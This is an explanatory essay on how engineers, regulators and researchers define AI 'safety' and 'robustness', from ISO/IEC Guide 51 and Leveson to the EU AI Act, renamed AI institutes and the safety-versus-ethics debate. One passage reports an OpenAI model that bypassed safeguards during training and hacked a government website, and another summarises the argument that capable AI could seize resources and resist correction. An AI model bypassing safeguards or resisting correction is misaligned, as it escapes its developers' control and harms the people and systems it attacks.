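# What "safe and robust" AI means, and who decides when it is safe enough

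## What does it mean to say that a technology is safe?

Engineers and regulators call a product, machine or industry safe when its risk of harm stays below a level that people are prepared to accept. This does not require complete freedom from danger, which almost no technology offers. Aircraft crash and medicines have side effects, yet most people call both safe. Much of the vocabulary for discussing safety comes from work on factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and governments and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

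The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards for industries worldwide. They also issue joint advice, known as Guide 51, to the committees that write those standards. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines the main terms.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. A tank of petrol beside a school is the same hazard as an identical tank in an empty field, but the risk is much greater because more people are exposed to it.

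What counts as the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), discusses a store of flammable liquid. HSE prefers to treat the storage as the hazard, although one could argue that the true hazard is the liquid's chemistry. Focusing on the storage leads to practical measures, such as keeping less of the liquid, switching to a safer one, or building a better store.

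ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a particular context, based on its current values. Designers are supposed to identify the likely users, the intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee, then list the hazards, estimate the risks, and reduce any risk that is too high, repeating these steps until the risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC rank the ways to reduce risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then warnings to the user, since guards break and people ignore instructions. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk.

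Other standards use the same words differently. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the Guide 51 definition for AI because it concerns harm to people. Under ISO 31000's definition, a company managing risks to its own objectives could properly rank a lawsuit above an injury.

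### Acceptable to whom?

The other classic definition is older. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, William Lowrance proposed that a thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable. Davis discussed the argument in a Physics Today editorial, *Public safety* (1976), writing that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety and can only measure or estimate risk. The public or its representatives, Davis wrote, must then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

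The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 has the same two parts, an amount of risk and a judgment of that amount, and so do related definitions. The guide's first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the car industry's standard for electronic systems defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), who works on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the car industry's definition sets the bar too low, because a car meets it merely by not being dangerous enough for a recall. He illustrates the point by asking whether one would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible.

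Measuring a technology's risk does not settle whether it is safe. Two people may agree that a machine will kill one user in a million each year and still disagree about whether it is safe, without either being mistaken. Calling something safe therefore always leaves open who made that judgment. Guide 51 leaves it to "society", which is vague, and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. HSE distinguishes the two, defining a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure certain benefits, confident that somebody is keeping it under control. Some of the people who bear the risk may never have agreed to it. HSE's usage seems more candid, because it makes clear that a regulator can declare a risk tolerable over the objections of those who live next to it.

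Measuring and judging are harder to separate than Davis suggested, because analysts make value judgments when they decide which harms to count, before they calculate anything. HSE concedes that many risk assessments depend on assumptions about the relative value of risks and benefits, or about what the study should cover, and that people who reject those assumptions will reject the result. Its example is the dispute over the plan to dump the Brent Spar oil platform in mid-ocean.

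Lowrance's definition also does not fit ordinary speech well. According to figures in TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards*, mountaineers accept a yearly risk of death of around one in a hundred. They accept it because they want to climb, but few of them would call the sport safe. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that people often use "safe" in comparative form, which counts against reading it as all-or-nothing. ISO/IEC advises committees to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers are likely to take it as a promise of no risk at all.

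### Why a reliable system can still be dangerous

Safety is easy to confuse with reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. The engineer Nancy Leveson has spent much of her career distinguishing the two. The simplest example in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The plant is highly reliable because it does what its owners built it to do, but it endangers its neighbours.

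Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. An operator who prevents an accident by departing from the written procedure has acted unreliably but safely. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

Her larger point is that safety is a property of whole systems, including the people and the surroundings. In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall. Similarly, guidance software that worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

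Leveson goes further in that column. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements; the requirements themselves were at fault. This claim needs some care, because with hindsight almost any accident can be taken as proof that the requirements were incomplete. Even so, testing a program against its specification can reveal where the two disagree, but not that the specification is dangerous.

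She is equally critical of numerical estimates of risk. She reports that in virtually every accident she examined, the system's risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. That is a serious warning, but a sample of only accidents leaves out the cases where the assessment was right, so it cannot show how often assessments are wrong.

### Accidents and attackers

Leveson defines an accident as involving an unplanned loss, which excludes sabotage because the saboteur plans the loss. Engineers therefore tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who intend harm, and the two require different reasoning about probability.

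Suppose a plant has two identical valves in a row to contain a gas, and each fails by chance once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million demands. That figure does not cover deliberate attacks, because a person who has learned to force one valve can force the other the same night. Unlike corrosion, an attacker also searches for the weakest point and tries again after a failure.

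Misuse falls between the two. ISO/IEC ask designers to allow for uses that the supplier did not intend but that result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. This clearly covers a toddler who swallows a battery, but less clearly a criminal who buys a product to hurt someone. Koopman includes intentional abuse among the things a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. In AI, "robustness" covers both accidents and attacks, since it refers to how well a system keeps performing when conditions change, whether by chance or because an opponent changed them.

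### The same number of deaths, two different risks

Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts often reduce risk to a single number, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. When the harm is measured in deaths, this number is the expected number of deaths per year. A hypothetical town of 100,000 people, with a fleet of trucks and a gas terminal, illustrates what the number leaves out.

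| | Truck fleet | Gas terminal |
|---|---|---|
| How people die | One a year on average, in separate crashes | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Average yearly risk to one resident | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of thirty years without a death | Practically nil | About 97% |

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will die from the activity in a year. For someone near the terminal, it is the probability of an explosion (0.001) multiplied by the probability of dying in one (0.01), or 1 in 100,000. Regulators limit individual risk so that nobody carries a disproportionate share. HSE's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for people outside the workforce who bear a risk for the sake of society at large, and the average risk from each business is well below that. But if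 all the crashes happened on one street with 500 residents, each of them would face a yearly risk of 1 in 500, twenty times the limit.

Societal risk concerns accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The terminal fails this test because its explosion is five times as frequent as that, while the trucks are nowhere near failing it.

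HSE took the figure from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable after improvements to the sites and discussion in Parliament. The figure applies directly only to major industrial sites. In June 2025, HSE was moving the 2001 framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

Public bodies can set different limits for the same disaster. According to TU Delft, the Dutch reference line for industrial sites allows accidents with *n* or more deaths a yearly frequency of 0.001 divided by *n* squared, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. At 50 deaths, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. The two limits are not quite equivalent, because Dutch authorities may exceed theirs if they give reasons. Still, most of the gap comes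 from how much each government dreads a catastrophe, which no measurement could resolve.

Someone who counts every death equally has no reason to fear the terminal more, and could add that money spent on it might save more lives on the roads. HSE answers that a disaster also destroys trust in the regulator and the government. The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. After thirty years the terminal would very probably have a spotless record, but the town could learn almost nothing from it about the risk of an explosion.

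A small risk can also become a public matter as a technology spreads. In TU Delft's example, a car has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause about one death a century, while ten million would cause about a hundred a year, although no single car is more dangerous.

### Frontier models and AI agents

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer program runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The model therefore learns its behaviour from data, without a programmer writing it line by line. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, able to draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a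 web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

This makes the older vocabulary harder to apply, starting with reliability. Leveson notes that a system with no requirements, stated or assumed, cannot fail, because any behaviour is acceptable. The requirements for a valve are easy to write down. The developer of a model that will respond to almost any request can set general rules but cannot list every right response in advance.

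The Guide 51 procedure runs into a similar difficulty early, at the step of identifying the intended use and foreseeable misuse. What a frontier system can do depends on the setting, how the user words a request and which tools are connected to it. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating its misuse to be immature, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also count deceptive content and biased outputs among the safety risks of frontier AI, and these can cause harm other than injury or loss of property. Anyone who calls such a system safe has to decide which harms count before estimating how likely they are.

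## What do people mean by "AI safety", and why do they disagree?

Most disputes about AI safety start from differences over which harms the phrase covers. Some people use it for any harm that an AI system causes, and others only for the gravest. Governments often mean protection from threats to national security, while companies tend to mean that a product does what its maker wants. People often use one of these meanings without noticing that their listeners have another in mind.

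### Any harm at all

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest meaning, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems. Someone studying racial bias in hiring software therefore works in the same field as someone studying whether a future AI might seek power. The definition excludes work on whether a company's power over the public is legitimate, and much work on justice for people whom an algorithm has already wronged.

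Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that the field often uses a narrower one. The Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger of powerful AI with the wrong goals as the reason it was founded. Wikipedia's article opens with a definition that covers accidents and misuse of every kind, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. These are selected quotations, so they show that the narrow usage is common but not how common it is.

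They give two arguments for the broad definition. First, it explains why the field's central projects belong together. Much of the everyday work, such as making models resist manipulated inputs, concerns existing systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text that developers trained them on. Second, a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent should do better than one that rules some projects out in advance.

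The second part proves less than it seems to. A community that ranks every project correctly will prevent more harm, but ranking them correctly is hard. Someone who gives human extinction a one-in-a-hundred chance will order the same projects differently from someone who gives it one in a billion, and the Safety Conception offers no way to decide who is right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. They answer that it would keep its priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it would not.

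### Extinction and discrimination

Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that preventing catastrophe should come first. He told an interviewer that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes and criticises this remark and a similar one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias.

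The underlying argument is that as AI systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision, and training may give them goals their developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, so such a system would have reason to gather them and to resist people who got in the way. People might then be unable to correct the mistake. Every step is open to dispute, and critics have long called the argument speculative, but that criticism has lost some force. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The episode came nowhere near causing extinction, but it did involve a system acting outside its developer's control.

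The AI ethics tradition starts from harms researchers have already documented. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face-analysis software made more errors on some groups than on others, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care. The best argument for this view is that the victims exist and investigators can measure the harm to them. Its holders also object to the word "catastrophe", because what counts as one depends on who is asked. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfake photographs are "not existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

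Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name the complaint each side makes about the other. Ethics researchers make the "distraction argument" that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Engineers make the "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

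Tegmark's remark, taken strictly, shows only that extinction would be worse than discrimination, which few people deny. To decide where to spend the next million pounds, a funder also needs to know how likely extinction is and how much the money would reduce that chance.

### National security, and products that obey

Governments tend to define AI safety by threats to the state and its citizens. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not gain the benefits of AI without reducing its risks (Kyle, 2025). Almost everyone accepts that governments have a duty to protect people from attack, and defence scientists know things about weapons that AI companies do not. But this definition covers harm from criminals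 and foreign powers much better than harm from the government itself, for instance through surveillance.

In its narrowest sense, AI safety means that a product behaves as its maker intends. DSIT's announcement *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) refers to people "working to ensure AI behaves as intended", and a White House accord on AI contains the same phrase. Researchers call a large part of this problem alignment. There is a strong case for putting alignment first, because a developer who cannot get a system to follow instructions cannot rely on telling it to avoid harm. But the maker's intentions may themselves be the problem. Leveson's chemical plant would count as safe in this sense, even though it poisoned the neighbours while running just as its owners wished.

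### One chatbot, five verdicts

Suppose a city's housing office buys a chatbot to shortlist applicants for flats. The supplier trains a modest language model on the office's past decisions and specifies that it should rank people as the staff did. The staff tended to mark down applicants who wrote in a dialect common among the city's Black residents, so the chatbot does too. Of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 write in the dialect. The chatbot shortlists 10% of them, compared with 15% of equally qualified applicants who don't write in it. At the higher rate, 100 more of the dialect writers would reach the list.

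| Meaning of "safe" | What a tester would ask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No harm of any kind | Does anyone lose by it? | Fails |
| No catastrophe | Could it kill many people or escape control? | Passes |
| No present injustice | Does it treat some groups worse? | Fails |
| National security | Does it help with weapons or hacking? | Passes |
| Behaves as intended | Does it rank as the supplier specified? | Passes |

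The last verdict depends on whose intention counts. If the office wanted fair rankings but the supplier wrote a poor specification, the chatbot can meet the specification without serving the office's purpose.

If the supplier removes the bias and switches to a frontier model that can find flaws in other organisations' software, the new chatbot will treat applicants equally but might fail the tests for catastrophe and national security unless the supplier adds safeguards. Neither version clearly passes under the broadest meaning of safety, because almost any widely used product harms someone. No product can be approved under that meaning without a stated level of tolerable risk.

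### A term that rivals can share

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes "AI safety" as a boundary object, something that different communities can work on together while each understands it in its own way. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety included civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models. An official who cared about only one of these could still support the order.

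The same vagueness helps whoever has the most influence over how the word is used. Wang argues that US controls on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but are also treated as safety measures in talk of an AI cold war. Companies can also broaden the term. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traces the vocabulary of OpenAI's website and publications. "Safety" was rare there from 2016 to 2018 and became a technical term in 2019. Its use rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, as the company attached it to risk, governance and its own committees. On the website, it came to cover related concerns too.

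Wang compares two American texts meant to make AI safe. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights focused on systems in normal use. Its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", called for limits on the use of data, independent audits, and protection against harms that include discrimination. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with certain AI models that might cause mass casualties or great financial damage, including when used maliciously. A model could satisfy either text and still violate the other. Our housing chatbot would have violated the Blueprint's principle but probably not SB 1047.

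Some of the difference comes from the legal form. The Blueprint was not binding, so it could be broad, whereas a bill that sets penalties for companies has to define fairly exactly what it punishes.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, think the loose use of these words is dangerous, above all in weapons and other military systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which is taking terms from safety engineering and stripping them of their original content, so products appear to meet standards that they do not meet.

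Their first example is "safety", which they define as Guide 51 does. They argue that AI developers have confused safety with alignment or with a model's lack of dangerous capabilities. An engineer would ask what harm a particular system might do in a particular setting, even when it works as designed.

The second term is "safety case", which ordinarily means an argument that a system stays within a risk limit set beforehand. Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order and uses a safety case to set its target for robustness. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast such frameworks with the grades that engineers use for protective equipment. Equipment of the top grade may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. The claims they criticise, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", include no such figure and no definition of catastrophe.

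They make a similar point about "red-teaming", which in computer security means staging an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the safeguards, which reveals little about the organisation.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to undefined terms partly because they think such terms let developers decide how much risk is tolerable. For example, a military officer who reads "safety case" may assume that the usual standard applies. Following the engineer Chauncey Starr, Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide how much risk to accept. They also think the vagueness does political harm. In 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for reliable power plants, even though safety engineering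 is much of what makes power plants reliable.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety engineering has no precedent for harm from AI agents that act on their own, and that a field limited to its methods would exclude theoretical work on what such agents might do, as well as proposals for licensing. This is a good argument against making AI safety a branch of engineering, but it does not justify using an engineering term for something engineers would not recognise.

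Other researchers have responded by trying to apply safety-case methods properly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to a hypothetical argument about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. It reports difficulty working out what some words in the argument meant, and notes that the method has no procedure for deciding whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concedes that safety cases for AI alignment borrow the name but differ significantly from established practice. The critics seem to have been largely right about the facts of how this term has been used. It is harder to establish whether developers emptied the term of meaning to win approval or simply had little experience of using it, and these attempts to use it properly fit the second explanation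 at least as well.

The engineering tradition is also less uniform than the charge implies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), another attack on the AI industry's idea of safety, draws on Leveson's view that safety belongs to whole systems of people and machines. It defines the goal as eliminating losses in all foreseen conditions, and distinguishes this from keeping them below a tolerable probability, which is what Guide 51 requires. Critics who want developers to return to the original meaning would have to choose between these goals. Under either one, a developer would still have to name the system and the setting, which a general claim that a model is safe does not do.

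### Two institutes change their names

In 2025, the disagreement over what "AI safety" means reached UK government policy. The UK had announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

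Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, saw the change as a pivot from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and made it harder for affected people to contest its work.

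Both sides have a point, because the institute's stated remit changed more than its work. The original remit covered all the risks of AI, but its staff had concentrated on severe ones. Kyle's letter assigned bias to other schemes in the technology department and still allowed that risks might come "from the models themselves". Since then, work on loss of control has grown. In October 2026 ministers announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and confirmed that the institute was testing new frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had abolished the technology department in July 2026, moving its duties to a new business department and the institute to the Cabinet Office, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported.

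The new name does not match researchers' vocabulary well. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for resistance to deliberate attacks on an AI system. By that rule, a model that slips out of control is a safety problem, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters is not a security problem, because the fraudster has not attacked an AI system. "Security" in the institute's name means national security. Chinese engineers would find the change hard to express because they have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains.

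Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also examine rival countries' AI for hidden backdoors and guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

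Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the same announcement as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's reading holds for the testing for weapons and hacking, which did continue, but the duty to defend an industry abroad is hard to describe as safety in any of the five senses. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that testers can already measure, and loss of control is difficult to demonstrate before it happens.

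### How far apart are the two literatures?

Three studies have counted papers to find out whether safety and ethics researchers form separate camps. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selecting them with lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and then checking them with a language model. They labelled each paper by the terms it contained, and about 45% had only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors of the same kind. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

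The division is real but less sharp than the headline figure makes it look. Roytburg and Miller stress that 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps run through 1% of authors. When the labels were shuffled, the figure was 52.9%, so most of that concentration is normal for such networks. Of the repeat authors, 51% had used terms from both lists.

Silva and Oduro used a much larger collection, 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years, and had a language model sort them by title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Only 28 papers covered topics related to catastrophe, such as scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological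 risk.

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, modelled on company frameworks, and classified most work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge that this choice guarantees part of their result. They also did not count a mention of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people, which must lower the 11%. The absence of Black communities from the safety papers is harder to attribute to these choices, and so is the small number of papers on catastrophe, the subject that supposedly defines the field.

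A broader survey of the research gives a different picture. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", added influential papers that others cited, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and much of the rest with attacks on models and with machines that learn by trial and error under safety constraints. They conclude that AI safety extends older engineering practice and should welcome people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. However, their search would have found plenty of ordinary engineering whatever the field was like, because "robust" was one of the terms. It also ended in November 2023, before most of the company frameworks that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise.

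### Which harms get tests and money

How a company defines safety determines which harms trigger action. Silva and Oduro report that most developers' safety frameworks set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA, which sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. At most other companies, the housing chatbot could keep passing over the same 100 people without reaching any limit that required the company to act.

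Public funding follows a similar pattern. In October 2026 the British government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. In the US, a bipartisan draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, with AI security among its main tasks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. People who put preventing catastrophe first can defend these priorities, and recent hacking by AI models strengthens their case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders and companies to compare all harms on their merits and abolish separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

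When safety and ethics teams work separately, they can miss the harm that safety measures do. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training work badly for some groups, especially speakers of African American English. Nearly all the researchers who discovered this published it as ethics research.

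## What do official standards require when they ask for "safe and robust" AI?

Governments have written the words "safe" and "robust" into principles, guidance, laws and technical standards. Most of these texts require developers to keep the risk from an AI system reasonable, appropriate or acceptable, and leave someone else to decide how much risk that is. The main exception is China's standard for chatbots and similar services, which sets pass rates.

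The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and revised it in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, lending and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices. China's market regulator and the Standardization Administration of China, the country's national standards body, issued GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025.

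| Text | What a system must do | Numerical limit | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | Function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk | None | Nobody formally |
| NIST framework | Endanger nobody under defined conditions, and keep performing as circumstances vary | None | The organisation using the framework |
| EU AI Act | Leave only risk "judged to be acceptable", and be appropriately accurate, robust and secure | None in the law; the company sets its own | Usually the company, sometimes an outside body |
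| Chinese standard | Avoid 31 listed risks in its answers and refuse the right questions | 90% clean answers, 95% correct refusals | The company, outside testers and officials |

### Reasonable, appropriate and acceptable

The OECD's AI recommendation puts robustness, security and safety into one principle and defines none of them separately. AI systems should have all three throughout their lives, so that they "function appropriately" in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and do not pose "unreasonable" risks. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. The recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, and 47 jurisdictions adhere to it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The OECD wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time",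 and fewer governments would probably have signed a stricter one.

NIST defines both words, using definitions from an ISO/IEC specification. A safe AI system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A robust system maintains its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST adds that a robust system should also limit the harm it does in settings its designers did not expect.

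NIST's definition of "safe" mentions no probability, so, taken literally, it would rule out a system that endangered one user in a billion. The developer has some flexibility, however, because it usually sets the "defined conditions" under which the system must be safe. NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and, because the framework is voluntary, decide for itself whether it has stayed within that tolerance.

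The EU AI Act is binding, and its risk management procedure closely resembles the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to take measures in the guide's order: safer design as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that will use the system. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice the provider makes it first because it runs the risk management process.

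*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, similarly requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to *Recital 74* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

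Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand, and providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, so one company could require its CV-screening software to be right 80% of the time and another 95%, and both could comply if they could justify their choices.

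### How a company shows that it complies

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets the provider do this check itself. The housing chatbot from the previous section would very probably count as high-risk if its supplier sold it in the EU, because that category covers systems that decide who gets essential public assistance, including help with housing. Once the rules apply, the process would run roughly as follows.

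1. The supplier sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correcting faults.
2. It identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Discrimination is one of these risks, so it would not be enough that the chatbot ranked applicants as specified.
3. It tests the chatbot against its own thresholds and compiles technical documents to demonstrate compliance.
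4. Its staff compare the documents and procedures with the requirements of the Act.
5. The supplier signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that appears on many products sold in Europe, and registers the chatbot in an EU database.

National authorities can examine the system later and order the supplier to correct or withdraw it, but no outsider has to approve it first.

Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessment by a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national government has approved. AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may also involve a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The European Union's *Regulation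 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets manufacturers keep that option when they add AI, provided they also follow standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk AI.

Under European product law, manufacturers often assess their own products, and officials could hardly inspect every product before sale. A toymaker testing for lead uses a limit that someone else has set, but an AI provider that has no such limit chooses its own and then decides whether it has met it.

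### Standards that are not finished

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill much of this gap. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard for a legal requirement. If the Commission accepts what their committees draft, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way.

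The Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development later that month.

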